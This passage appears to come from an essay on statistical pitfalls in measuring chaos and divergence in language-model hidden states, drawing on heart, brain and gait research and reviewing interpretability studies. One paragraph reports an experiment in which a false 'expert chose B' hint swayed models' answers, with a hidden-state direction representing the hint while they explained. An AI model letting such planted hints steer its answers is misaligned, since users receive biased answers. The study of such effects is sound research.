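**Decision rule.** The researcher rejects a null hypothesis if the recording's error meets two conditions. It must be lower than all 99 surrogate errors, which gives a 1 percent test, and at least 10 percent below the median surrogate error, so that a tiny difference doesn't count. The claim requires all three rejections, so the researcher doesn't have to adjust the threshold for multiple tests.

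| Linear noise | Local wording | Architecture | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rejected | Any result | Any result | The claim has no support. Linear correlations may be enough, or the text may be too short. |
| Rejected | Not rejected | Any result | Words and phrases within sentences may explain the predictability. |
| Rejected | Rejected | Not rejected | Sentence order matters, but there is no evidence that training produced the effect. |
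| Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | The states have predictable structure that depends on both sentence order and the trained weights. |

If the recording's error is higher than that of every linear-noise surrogate, a flaw in the surrogates may be the cause. Schreiber and Schmitz warn that the iterated algorithm can itself introduce structure.

A model with stable dynamics could still lead to rejection of all three null hypotheses, since its states would also be predictable if it were following the plot of a story. None of these tests measures how a small disturbance grows, so a claim of chaos would still need perturbed runs or derivatives.

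A result from a single text also can't represent the whole model. The researcher could repeat the test on 40 unrelated texts. If the null hypothesis were true for all of them, three or more rejections at the 1 percent level would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

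## What heart, brain and gait research learned from the same statistics

In the 1980s, physiologists began computing dimensions and Lyapunov exponents from recordings of the body. Their signals were noisy, and they could not restart a brain or a heart from a slightly different state. Physiologists in four research programmes reported early successes, which fared very differently in later tests.

### Brain waves

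An electroencephalogram (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. In 1986, Agnessa Babloyantz and Alain Destexhe reported a correlation dimension of about 4 for the EEG in deep sleep and about 2 during an epileptic seizure, and concluded that brain activity follows a chaotic attractor. Many similar papers followed. In *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods*, Schreiber mentions one claiming that cigarette smoking optimizes the "dimensional complexity" of a measure of brain function.

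Theiler and Rapp (1996), in *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, reanalyzed EEG recordings from healthy people that had seemed to show a low dimension. They traced the result to oversampling, which fills a recording with pairs of states that are close only because little time separates them. They then used a version of the dimension-estimation algorithm that is less sensitive to such pairs and compared the recordings with surrogates. Filtered noise described the data better than a low-dimensional attractor did.

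Preliminary results from the same collaboration covered 220 signals from people who were resting or doing mental arithmetic. The researchers compared each signal with 39 surrogates in six different embeddings, which gave 52,800 dimension estimates. The dimension was also poor at distinguishing rest from mental activity, so it wasn't much use even as a label for brain states.

By the end of the 1990s, several groups had found no low-dimensional chaos in the EEG but some evidence of nonlinearity, which was weak in normal recordings and clearer in very long ones. Chaos does occur in nerve tissue. *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* (Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito, 2020) cites the giant nerve fibres of squid under periodic stimulation as one of a few unambiguous cases, in which researchers could compare their measurements with a good theoretical model.

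Experiments on living tissue didn't always settle the question either. Some researchers tried "chaos control" on networks of neurons that fire in spontaneous bursts. This technique uses small, well-timed nudges to hold a chaotic system near one of its unstable periodic orbits. Another group then applied the same criteria for chaos to a noise-driven simulated neuron known not to be chaotic. It met the criteria and responded to chaos control similarly to the real tissue.

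### The heartbeat

The time between heartbeats varies even in a healthy person at rest. In *Is the normal heart a periodic oscillator?*, Babloyantz and Destexhe (1988) analysed 36 electrocardiogram leads from four people with seven methods, including the correlation dimension and the Lyapunov exponent. They found dimensions between 3.6 and 5.2 and concluded that the heart's activity is deterministic and chaotic.

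Kanters, Holstein-Rathlou and Agner (1994), in *Lack of evidence for low-dimensional chaos in heart rate variability*, tested the intervals between heartbeats in ten healthy people lying at rest. For each recording, they made ten surrogates with the same linear correlations and the same distribution of values. The correlation dimension differed only slightly in the surrogates, so linear correlations accounted for most of it. A prediction test found nonlinear structure in the real data, but the prediction error grew more slowly with time than it would in a low-dimensional chaotic system.

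Other researchers continued to find chaos. In 1997, Chi-Sang Poon and Christopher Merrill reported that heart disease makes the heartbeat less chaotic. In 2001, Poon and Mauricio Barahona introduced a test called noise titration, named after the chemical procedure of adding alkali to an acid until an indicator changes colour. The analyst fits a linear and a nonlinear model to the data and compares their forecasts one step ahead. If the nonlinear model is significantly better, the analyst adds increasing amounts of random noise until its advantage disappears, and uses the amount required to measure how intense the chaos is.

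*Chaotic Signatures of Heart Rate Variability and Its Power Spectrum* (2009) applied this test to 12-minute segments of 24-hour recordings. It argues that the body's own noise has already titrated the data, so detecting nonlinearity alone is enough to prove chaos.

A simple counterexample shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose each value x is followed by −0.8|x| plus a random number with variance 1. If two copies of this system receive the same random numbers, the gap between them shrinks by at least 20 percent at every step, and the exponent is −0.22. But successive values are related nonlinearly, so the best linear forecast from the present value has a mean squared error of 1.20, compared with 1 for the correct nonlinear forecast. Given enough data, noise titration would detect this difference and classify the system as chaotic. In 2009, other researchers tested the method on coloured noise,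 whose successive values are correlated, and on other non-chaotic signals. In several examples, it failed to distinguish them from low-dimensional chaos.

By then, the journal *Chaos* had made the heartbeat the first subject of a series on controversial topics. PhysioNet's *Is the Normal Heart Rate Chaotic?* provided 15 recordings so that everyone could analyse the same data. Each recording had about 100,000 intervals between heartbeats. Five came from healthy people, five from patients with heart failure and five from patients with atrial fibrillation, an erratic rhythm. PhysioNet also supplied versions with almost all outliers removed, because many of the methods are extremely sensitive to outliers.

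The journal published eight papers in June 2009, along with an essay by Leon Glass that summarized the debate. According to Bianco, Scarciglia and colleagues (2024), in *Heart Rate Variability Series is the Output of a non-Chaotic System*, most of the studies Glass discussed were inconclusive. One reason is that breathing, several feedback loops and random events inside cells all affect the heart rate. Simulations have shown that the random release of a single chemical near the heart's natural pacemaker can produce an irregular rhythm that looks chaotic. In their contribution to the debate, Wessel, Riedl and Kurths (2009) showed that linear and nonlinear measures could separate the three groups of patients. They thought that settling the question of chaos would require studying the mechanisms, breathing in particular. The measures were useful for classifying patients whether or not any of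 the hearts were chaotic.

### An automated test for chaos

Toker and colleagues later combined several methods into a program that labels a recording as random, periodic or chaotic without any choices by the user. Its last step is the 0–1 test, which Georg Gottwald and Ian Melbourne developed. The test turns the data φ(1), φ(2), … into a walk on a plane:

$$p(n+1)=p(n)+\phi(n)\cos cn,\qquad q(n+1)=q(n)+\phi(n)\sin cn$$

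Each data value sets the length of one step in a walk, and the direction turns by a fixed angle c at every step. The walk normally stays within a limited area if the data are periodic, but if they are chaotic it drifts like a random walk, and its mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time. The score K is the correlation between that displacement and time, so it is close to 1 for chaos and close to 0 for periodic motion. The program takes the median of K over 100 random values of c.

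Random data also make the walk drift, so the 0–1 test mistakes noise for chaos. The program therefore does three other things first:

1. It compares the recording with two kinds of surrogates. The statistic is permutation entropy, which measures how evenly the possible rank orders of eight successive values occur. If the recording falls within the range of either kind, the program calls it random and stops.
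2. It removes measurement noise.
3. If successive values are too similar, it repeatedly halves the sampling rate.

The researchers tested the program on 100 simulated series of 10,000 values for each system and noise level. It was right almost every time on most systems, with some important exceptions. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100, with noise as a percentage of the signal's standard deviation.

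| System | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the cortex, chaotic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 83 |
| Lorenz system, chaotic | 100 | 100 | 97 | 82 | 36 |
| Ikeda map, chaotic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14 |
| Bounded random walk | 100 | 97 | 59 | 95 | 100 |
| Sine map driven by noise | 55 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 78 |

The program usually classified the noise-driven sine map as chaotic. Toker and colleagues suggest that either the map's internal noise was too weak to detect or the noise really does make the map chaotic. The program correctly classified all 35 real recordings with known answers, but 30 of them came from a single type of electronic circuit.

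When they ran it on the 15 shared heartbeat recordings, it labelled none as chaotic. It labelled 13 as random and the other two, both from patients with heart failure, as periodic. Bianco and colleagues used a modified 0–1 test on the same recordings and on 70 others. Every score was below their 0.9 threshold for chaos, and the highest for any of the 15 was 0.52. They conclude that the heartbeat comes from a regular system driven by noise.

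Their modification adds a term meant to allow for noise, but with their settings the published formula makes this term smaller than 10⁻⁵⁰. Unless the formula contains a misprint, the scores effectively come from the uncorrected test. That wouldn't explain the low scores, because the uncorrected test tends to find too much chaos. A more serious limitation is that they validated the method only on one-variable maps, while many interacting processes control the heart.

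Neither study found chaos in the heartbeat recordings, but noise could be hiding a chaotic component. Toker and colleagues found that the more internal noise a nonlinear system had, the more likely their program was to classify it as random.

The program has a greater weakness with short recordings. Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, compared six methods on simulated series with the lengths and noise levels typical of animal and plant populations. Their real series had between 30 and 197 observations. The error rates for five of the methods were:

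| Method | Chaotic series missed | Non-chaotic series called chaotic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent from fitted local rules | 29% | 4% |
| Permutation entropy | 26% | 18% |
| Recurrence analysis | 37% | 13% |
| Exponent measured directly from the data | 8% | 66% |
| Toker and colleagues' program | 73% | 2% |

The direct exponent couldn't distinguish divergence caused by chaos from divergence caused by noise. On short series, a finding of chaos from the direct exponent is therefore weak evidence, and so is a finding of no chaos from Toker and colleagues' program. The best method found chaos in 34 percent of 172 real population series. When the researchers cut the chaotic series to 30 observations, 42 percent of them were no longer classified as chaotic.

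### Predicting epileptic seizures

Researchers have also used Lyapunov exponents as warning signals, which doesn't require proving that anything is chaotic. Leonidas Iasemidis and colleagues computed short-term exponents from successive stretches of EEG at many electrodes. They reported that the exponents at certain electrodes fell and became more alike before a seizure. In a 2001 analysis of 58 seizures in five patients, they reported predicting 91 percent, on average 49 minutes ahead. A later survey lists no false-alarm rate for that analysis. Their *Adaptive epileptic seizure prediction system* (2003) describes a method meant to work in real time. The method requires only the time of the first seizure, which it uses to select electrodes, and then monitors how their exponents converge and diverge.

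Lai, Harrison and colleagues (2003), in *Inability of Lyapunov exponents to predict epileptic seizures*, used a standard chaotic system to show two obstacles to prediction, noise and the natural fluctuation of exponents over short times. The fluctuation can be large. For example, the system described in an earlier section stretches gaps fourfold in half of its states and leaves them unchanged in the other half, so its exponent is 0.69. If the two kinds of step occur in random order, an estimate from 100 steps has a standard deviation of 0.07, about the size of a real 10 percent fall in the exponent. Detecting that fall at three standard errors would require comparing two stretches of about 1,800 steps each, and collecting that much data would delay the warning.

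Lai and colleagues added a case study of a signal from one patient. Iasemidis, Tsakalis and colleagues (2005) published a comment on the paper, and Lai's group replied. The prediction system relies on the relation between several electrodes, so an argument about the exponent of one signal isn't enough to rule it out, but the system still had to predict seizures better than chance.

Chance can do surprisingly well. Winterhalder (2006) points out that even a predictor that ignores the EEG will catch most seizures if a long enough interval may pass between the alarm and the seizure. If alarms occur at random r times an hour on average, and an alarm counts as correct when a seizure follows within H hours, the share of seizures "predicted" is 1 − e^(−rH). With an average of 0.15 alarms an hour, or one about every seven hours, the shares are:

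| Interval allowed | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures "predicted" by chance | 7% | 14% | 36% | 59% | 83% |

Choosing the best electrodes afterwards makes the problem worse. Suppose a patient has five seizures and the interval is three hours. A random predictor has a 6 percent chance of catching at least four of them. With 50 independent random predictors, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will. To account for this, Ralph Andrzejak and colleagues proposed in 2003 that researchers keep the EEG measure as it is, replace the seizure times with randomized ones, and repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of electrodes.

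Many early successes in predicting seizures didn't last. In *On the predictability of seizures*, Mormann, Kreuz and colleagues (2003) noted that most of the positive studies had used short, selected recordings. One group reported that a different nonlinear measure anticipated 96 percent of 26 seizures in scalp recordings. When another group tried that measure and the correlation dimension on 12 seizures in 12 patients, it predicted none. An influential 2007 review found insufficient evidence that seizures could be predicted, according to *Seizure prediction* by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues.

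Prospects for seizure prediction have improved since then. In 2013, Mark Cook and colleagues reported a trial of an implanted device in 15 people, some of whom received useful warnings. The researchers trained the device on long recordings of each patient's own brain activity, then tested it on later seizures.

A researcher who claims that a divergence rate predicts a language model's reasoning errors could use the same controls. Alarms based on the rate should predict errors on new problems better than random alarms of the same frequency, with the layer, threshold and warning interval fixed in advance.

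### Walking

Gait researchers have had more success with the short-term divergence rate, which isn't meant to detect chaos. They attach sensors or markers to a person's body, reconstruct states from the recorded motion, and usually apply Rosenstein's method. They then take the slope of the resulting divergence curve over the first half stride or full stride. This slope indicates how quickly small differences between strides grow, and a higher rate is supposed to mean less stable walking.

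The rate has obvious faults as an estimate of a Lyapunov exponent. It comes from the first part of the curve, where random differences between neighbours can look like growth. It also depends on the length of the recording, because with more strides to choose from, each state has a closer nearest neighbour and the distance has further to rise. Suppose the states at a given point of the stride vary in three dimensions, and the distance between neighbours always reaches the same level after one stride. Recording 150 strides instead of 50 then brings the nearest neighbours closer by a factor of about 1.44 and raises the rate by 0.37 per stride, even though the person walks the same way.

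In 2009, Sjoerd Bruijn and colleagues tested how these estimates depend on the number of strides recorded. Nine healthy people walked on a treadmill at 3 and 5 kilometres an hour, and again at the faster speed during a Stroop task, in which they named the colour of a word's letters while ignoring the word itself. The researchers then resampled the long recordings. Longer recordings gave more precise estimates but also changed their values, so the researchers recommended comparing only recordings with the same number of strides. The short-term rate responded to both speed and the mental task, but the effect of the task was detectable only with more than 150 strides.

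If every recording has the same length and goes through the same procedure, much of the bias is the same for everyone and cancels in a comparison. Other differences, such as walking speed, can still distort the result. In 2000, Jonathan Dingwell and colleagues reported that people with nerve damage from diabetes walked more slowly and that the slower pace improved their stability by this kind of measure. Such patients are more likely to fall, but researchers who ignored speed could conclude that they were safer than healthy people.

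In a 2013 review, Bruijn and colleagues assessed measures of stability against theory, simulated walkers, experiments and records of actual falls. The short-term rate and simple measures of variability had the best support overall. Researchers also use a long-term rate, typically the slope of the same curve between the fourth and tenth strides. This rate looks more like a textbook exponent because it leaves out the initial jump, but it did poorly against simulations, experiments and falls.

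The rate is still hard to use on an individual patient. A 2018 systematic review by Sina Mehdizadeh found that studies of healthy people reported a wide range of values because they differed in how they designed the experiment, processed the data and calculated the exponent. So a doctor can't apply a threshold from one laboratory to a patient measured in another.

In the 1990s, Schreiber argued that most estimates from short, noisy data were dubious as absolute numbers, but that comparing them between groups, such as sick and healthy patients, was quite promising. He added that some of these comparisons were of little use because standard methods would have separated the groups equally well. For walking, the obvious alternative is stride variability, which is easier to compute. For a language model, it might be answer length or the gap between the top two token scores.

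### How measuring a model differs from measuring a body

Many of these disputes arose because nobody could repeat the event they had recorded. A cardiologist can't return a heart to its state 1,000 beats ago, change one detail and watch what happens, but a researcher can do this with a language model, as Jones's exactly matching runs showed. If the model samples its tokens at random, the researcher can save the random numbers and reuse them in a second run, so that random sampling isn't mistaken for sensitivity to a small change.

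The researcher can also read the model's complete state, whereas the heartbeat studies had to reconstruct the heart's state from the intervals between beats. The weights supply the rule for how the model's state changes, along with the rule's derivatives. Physiologists have these only for simulations of the body, which may leave out something important.

Toker and colleagues write that absolute certainty about chaos is possible only in a computer model without measurement noise, by running it several times from similar states. They recommend analysing such a model alongside the recordings whenever possible. A language model is already such a program, so a researcher with access to the weights has little reason to infer its stability from a recording alone. Its runs contain rounding error instead of measurement noise, and higher precision can reduce that error. The reruns also have to suit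 the question, because an ordinary text generator chooses tokens at a threshold and a network has a finite number of layers.

The models are harder to study in other ways. Each heartbeat recording in the 2009 debate had about 100,000 values of one quantity, whereas a model's written answer usually gives at most a few thousand states, each with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Toker and colleagues' program accepts only a single sequence of numbers, so a researcher would have to choose one coordinate or a combination of coordinates before looking at the results.

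The program's first step also needs many values. Eight numbers can occur in 40,320 orders, and a series of 1,000 values contains only 993 groups of eight successive numbers. Toker and colleagues found the program was still highly accurate on most of their simulated systems with 1,000 values. The 64 states from the layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain only 57 such groups, and six latent steps contain none.

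A person on a treadmill repeats nearly the same movement hundreds of times, so gait researchers can compare recordings stride by stride. A model's written answer has no such repeating unit, since its subject changes, its context grows with every token, and it may end after 200 tokens or 3,000. Researchers can still run a model on thousands of prompts under identical conditions and cut the recordings to the same number of tokens. That yields more comparable recordings than any patient could supply, but pooling them doesn't make any single trajectory longer.

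## From a valid statistic to a claim about what the model computes

Gait researchers can use a divergence rate to compare groups of walkers, but the rate does not explain how people stay upright. Similarly, even a perfectly measured statistic on a language model's activations does not show how the model uses them. The additional evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim.

A claim that the statistic predicts wrong answers must be tested on new problems. The statistic should also improve on simple predictors, such as the length of the answer. It doesn't need to be a true Lyapunov exponent for this purpose.

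Showing that reasoning models have different dynamics from ordinary ones requires comparing several models of each kind, matched in size and architecture. Otherwise the difference could come from the width of the hidden states or from one unusual training run. Computing the same statistics on untrained models shows how much of the difference the architecture produces by itself.

To support a claim that the dynamics explain how a model reaches its answers, researchers need an intervention. They predict how a change to the dynamics will affect the answers, then make the change and check the prediction. A change of equal size that doesn't alter the dynamics should not have the same effect.

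### Recurrence and step length as predictors of errors

Pham, Jafari and Salim (2026), in *Is my model “mind blurting”?*, computed recurrence statistics for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as it solved logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The model gave ten answers to each of 360 puzzles, 40 at each of nine sizes, for 3,600 answers in all. For each answer, they marked the closest 10 percent of pairs of last-layer states. They measured how many marks formed diagonal lines, how many formed vertical or horizontal lines, and how much the diagonals varied in length. They tracked these measures through each answer in windows of 150 tokens and trained a classifier on their averages, variability and trends. They kept all ten answers to a puzzle in either the training or the test data, so the classifier was never tested on a puzzle from its training data.

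A classifier using the recurrence statistics correctly predicted whether an answer was right 85.0 percent of the time, and one using only answer length did so 85.6 percent of the time. Puzzle size is also a strong predictor, since the model solved 94 percent of the easiest puzzles and 2 percent of the hardest. Guessing "correct" for the sizes the model usually solves and "wrong" for the others would be right 77.8 percent of the time. Both classifiers' accuracy may therefore come partly from differences in puzzle size. Comparing answers within each size would show how much recurrence and length each predict beyond it.

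Recurrence correctly identified which of the nine sizes a puzzle had 36.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.0 percent for length and 11 percent for chance. So it contains some information that length doesn't. But the text may contain the same information in a simpler form, because an answer to a five-house puzzle will probably mention house 5.

Recurrence statistics also depend on the number of states. For example, if a measure rises by 0.3 over an answer, its slope per token is half as large when the answer is twice as long. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (2026) deals with this by comparing blocks of 500 points drawn from random places in each trajectory.

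Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, used a simpler statistic called StALT. It measures how far the hidden state moves from one token to the next:

$$\text{StALT}=\Big\langle\,\sum_{l}w_l(t)\,\big\lVert h_l(t)-h_l(t-1)\big\rVert\,\Big\rangle_{t}$$

Here hₗ(t) is the hidden state at token t after layer l, and the angle brackets denote an average over the answer's tokens. The weights w are largest for the layers that change the state most. In most of the reported tests, using only the layer with the largest change gave practically the same results, so StALT is close to the average step length at that layer. It is computed from a single trajectory, so it doesn't measure whether neighbouring trajectories separate.

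They tested whether StALT could distinguish correct from wrong answers on five benchmarks without training a classifier. The table gives the average AUC across them. Shorter answers and lower entropy (less uncertainty about the next token) were counted as signs of a correct answer.

| Reasoning model | StALT | Answer length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
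| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

StALT predicted correctness better than answer length only in the Qwen3 family, where Furuya and Tanimura had first noticed the pattern. In the other two models, length was the better predictor on all five benchmarks. StALT seems to measure more than length, because it still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, but Furuya and Tanimura report that check for only one model on one benchmark.

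They also conclude that the signal lies mainly in how far the state moves, not in how much its direction changes, because a version based on cosine similarity often scored below chance. But an AUC far below 0.5 is informative, because the prediction can be reversed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the cosine version scored 0.16 for Qwen3-8B. Reversing it would give 0.84, higher than StALT's 0.81. If the score is the similarity itself, as their description suggests, correct answers tended to have both longer steps and larger changes of direction.

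For Qwen3-1.7B on a harder set of mathematics problems, the first quarter of the answer gave an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.78 for the whole answer. Furuya and Tanimura suggest that StALT could therefore monitor answers as the model writes them. But an answer's length isn't known until it ends, so a practical test would use the first 500 or 1,000 tokens instead of the first quarter.

### A stability condition used to train a classifier

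Aleksandr Lyapunov, after whom the exponent is named, also found a way to prove that a system is stable without calculating its path. The proof requires a function that is lowest at a resting point and falls as the system runs. The energy of a pendulum with friction is such a function, so we can use it to prove that the pendulum will come to rest.

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, borrow this idea to train a probe, a small network that reads a model's hidden states. The probe also receives δ, the size of a disturbance to those states, and outputs its confidence V, between 0 and 1, that the model can answer correctly. Its training objective combines the usual penalty for wrong predictions with a penalty for confidence that rises with δ:

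$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\max\left(0,\frac{\partial V}{\partial\delta}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, λ is only the weight of the second penalty. The method neither estimates a Lyapunov exponent nor tests Lyapunov's condition, which compares the function before and after the system takes a step. The penalty instead compares disturbances of different sizes at the same moment. Because the probe receives δ as an input, it could satisfy the penalty for any model with a rule such as V = 0.8 − 0.3δ. Luan and colleagues found that the probe's average confidence for Qwen-3-4B fell smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50 as δ increased. They present this as verification of the Lyapunov property, but they trained the probe to behave this way.

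The probe works fairly well as a classifier. Luan and colleagues scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a probe finds most positive cases with few false alarms. On a trivia benchmark, it beat an ordinary probe by 2.3 to 7.6 points out of 100 in four language models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gain was less than one point. Their table implies an average gain of 2.3 points over all four text benchmarks, although the body of the paper gives 6.2 percent.

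Removing the stability penalty lowered the trivia scores by 3.0 to 5.3 points, so the penalty helps. Removing the disturbed examples lowered the score by 4.1 points in one model and changed it by less than a point in the other three. If the probe worked by recognizing unstable regions, removing those examples should have lowered the scores more. Probes trained on trivia scored 5 to 21 points lower on two other benchmarks than probes trained on those benchmarks. Luan and colleagues didn't run this transfer test on an ordinary probe, so it is unclear whether the penalty helps with new kinds of questions.

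### How a divergence rate can track errors without any growth

A divergence rate can predict errors even in a system where small differences never grow. Suppose we run a text generator like the earlier threshold example twice, the second time with a slight disturbance. The distance between the runs stays at 0.0001 until they choose different tokens, then jumps to 1. If the chance of a different choice is 0.002 per token, 18 percent of pairs separate within 100 tokens. The natural logarithm of the distance rises by 9.21 in those pairs, so the average rate across all pairs is 0.18 × 9.21 / 100, or 0.017 per token. The table shows the effect of changing one feature at a time.

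| Change | Pairs that separate | Rate per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.017 |
| Near ties between tokens are five times as common | 63% | 0.058 |
| The answer, and the window, are 1,000 tokens long | 86% | 0.008 |
| Half the tokens copy an earlier phrase and can't differ | 10% | 0.009 |
| Hidden states are twice as long | 10% | 0.009 |

The length of the hidden states matters because each block rescales its input. If a vector is twice as long, the same disturbance therefore changes the token scores about half as much, which halves the chance that the model chooses a different token.

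These features can also differ between correct and wrong answers. In the studies above, wrong answers tended to be longer and more uncertain. *TRACES* (2026) reports that incorrect reasoning contains more loops. In Furuya and Tanimura's tests, raw step lengths, which increase with the norm of the hidden states, separated correct from wrong answers with an AUC of up to 0.82. The features are also related to each other. *ARES* (2025) finds that longer responses contain more highly uncertain tokens.

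Suppose near ties are five times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, and nothing else differs. If we flag every answer whose two runs separate within 100 tokens, we catch 63 percent of the wrong answers and mistakenly flag 18 percent of the correct ones. That gives an AUC of 0.73, about as good as StALT in the Qwen3 models. The detector would be useful, but the gap between the top two token scores in a single run would give much the same information.

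To test whether a divergence rate adds predictive information, a researcher should first build a predictor from answer length, repetition, hidden-state length and entropy, then check whether including the rate improves its predictions on held-out problems.

### Too few independent answers and too many analyses

A long answer provides thousands of hidden states, but they all come from one attempt at one problem. Suppose a researcher compares ten correct answers with ten wrong ones, each 3,000 tokens long. Suppose also that local divergence rates vary randomly from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the average rate varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of 0.045. Treating all 60,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.004, so a chance difference of 0.045 would appear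 to be about 11 standard errors from zero.

Repeated answers to the same puzzle cause a milder version of this error. Pham and colleagues report that recurrence identified puzzle size better than length did, by a statistically significant margin, in seven of eight test sets. Each set contained about 450 answers but only about 45 puzzles. The usual form of their test treats the answers as independent, so its p-values are probably too small. Resampling whole puzzles would avoid the problem.

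Trying many analyses can also make a useless statistic look good. With 28 layers, three distance measures and four window lengths, there are 336 versions of a statistic. If a statistic is unrelated to correctness, its AUC for 100 correct and 100 wrong answers varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 336 independent versions would have an AUC of about 0.62 on average. Real versions are correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

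*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and tests many combinations of layer and principal component. Some correlate "significantly" with whether the review is positive. Correcting for multiple tests removes such weak correlations, but it doesn't help when random networks produce large effects. The paper therefore also recommends comparing a trained model with randomized and partly trained versions of the same network.

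Researchers can choose the layer, distance and window on one set of problems and test only that choice on another. If they have too few problems to split, they can repeat the entire search after shuffling the "correct" and "wrong" labels across problems. Andrzejak and colleagues proposed a similar approach for seizure times.

### Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones

The number of models tested matters more than the number of problems when a claim is about kinds of model. Furuya and Tanimura first compared Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model. The two also differ in maker, size and training data, so reasoning training is only one possible cause of the difference in results.

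*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) instead used six pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model of the same family and size. On 500 problems each in programming, mathematics and logic, it measured directness, which is the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the length of the path between them.

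Length alone makes paths less direct. A high-dimensional random walk has a directness of about 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Harder problems lead to longer answers, so a model's path appears less direct on them. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73, but it became +0.41 after Gjølbye and colleagues removed the part of directness that answer length predicted.

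| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Ordinary models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic | +0.26 | +0.24 |

In programming, the reasoning model had the higher corrected correlation in all six pairs. If the pairs were independent and the two kinds of model did not differ, all six would agree in direction only 1 time in 32. The evidence is slightly weaker than that because two pairs share an ordinary model. The difference remained under four ways of correcting for length, though its size varied. In logic, the two kinds of model behaved almost alike, so a more direct path on harder problems is not a general sign of reasoning training.

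### Changing the dynamics to test an explanation

Furuya and Tanimura call some of their experiments interventions, but they changed the model or the task and then measured StALT. On mathematics problems, StALT was higher in the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B than in the base version, and it rose again when they switched on the reasoning version's thinking mode. When they supplied part of a worked solution, StALT fell for both correct and wrong answers. These results fit the idea that StALT increases with the amount of reasoning a model has to do.

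On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the prediction failed. StALT was highest with thinking switched off and returned to the base model's level with thinking on, even though accuracy improved substantially. The paper suggests that recalling facts dilutes the average in long answers. This could be right, but the explanation came after the result, so it needs a new test. None of these experiments shows that larger movements help the model reason, because none changes the movements directly.

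Gjølbye and colleagues intervened more directly by pushing hidden states along a direction that encodes problem difficulty, but the shape of the trajectory didn't change in proportion to the push. They conclude that the cause of the relationship remains unknown.

An intervention that changes the answer can still support the wrong explanation. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models a false hint, such as that an expert had chosen option B. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing the suggested option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the hidden states that represented the hint while the model explained its answer. In the strongest case, changing the states along this direction had a clear effect, much larger than that of a comparable random direction. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that said which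 hint each example contained and fitted a new direction in the same way, the new direction still produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on the hint's identity.

A study of divergence rates could use the same control. A researcher would find a direction that lowers the rate, then find a second direction after shuffling the measured rates between problems, and shift the activations by the same amount along each. If both shifts improve the answers equally, the rate doesn't explain the improvement. The researcher should also choose the layer and the size of the shift before the final test.

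A hidden state can also contain information that the model doesn't use. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes taking a hidden state from a written solution and inserting it into a run where the model had to answer immediately. This often produced the correct answer, even when the written solution had ended in a wrong answer. In those cases, the state contained enough information to solve the problem, but the model had not used it in the original run.

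In looped models, the training penalty described earlier changed both the exponents and the harm done by extra passes, but it may have changed other things too. A true exponent allows a more precise prediction. If an edit lowers it from +0.05 to −0.05 per pass, a small gap that grew about 150-fold over 100 passes should instead shrink by the same factor. If drift ruined the answers, they should also stop getting worse with extra passes, and an edit of the same size that leaves the exponent at +0.05 shouldn't help.

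### Whether trajectories are the right thing to study

Some researchers doubt that such statistics can reveal much about a model's computation, however well they are measured. The question came up in a discussion of simulator theory, which treats a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as what it simulates. *Simulators seminar sequence 2 semiotic physics* proposed studying generated text with concepts from dynamical systems, such as attractors and chaos.

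One reader objected that physicists often study how a simple rule produces complicated patterns over many steps. In a language model, the rule is already extremely complicated, and running it repeatedly may not add much complexity. On this view, researchers should study the network's internal workings rather than treat it as a black box and describe its output.

Simple maps support part of this objection. The logistic map, the tent map and the rule "double x and drop the whole-number part" all have an exponent of ln 2, although each does different arithmetic. We can't infer the rule from the exponent, so even an exact value for a language model would be compatible with many different computations.

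The reader also acknowledged that the objection depends on where most of the model's computation happens. Trajectories would matter more if models relied more on long chains of reasoning and less on a single pass through the network, and reasoning models have since moved in that direction.

However, *A note on semiotic physics* argues that some properties of a model appear only when it runs repeatedly. In the seminar post's example, a model can write only 0 or 1, as if recording coin flips. Once it has written the same digit four or five times in a row, it almost always writes it again. Someone who studied only the first prediction would miss this loop. Research on the network's components could then explain why each repetition makes another more likely.

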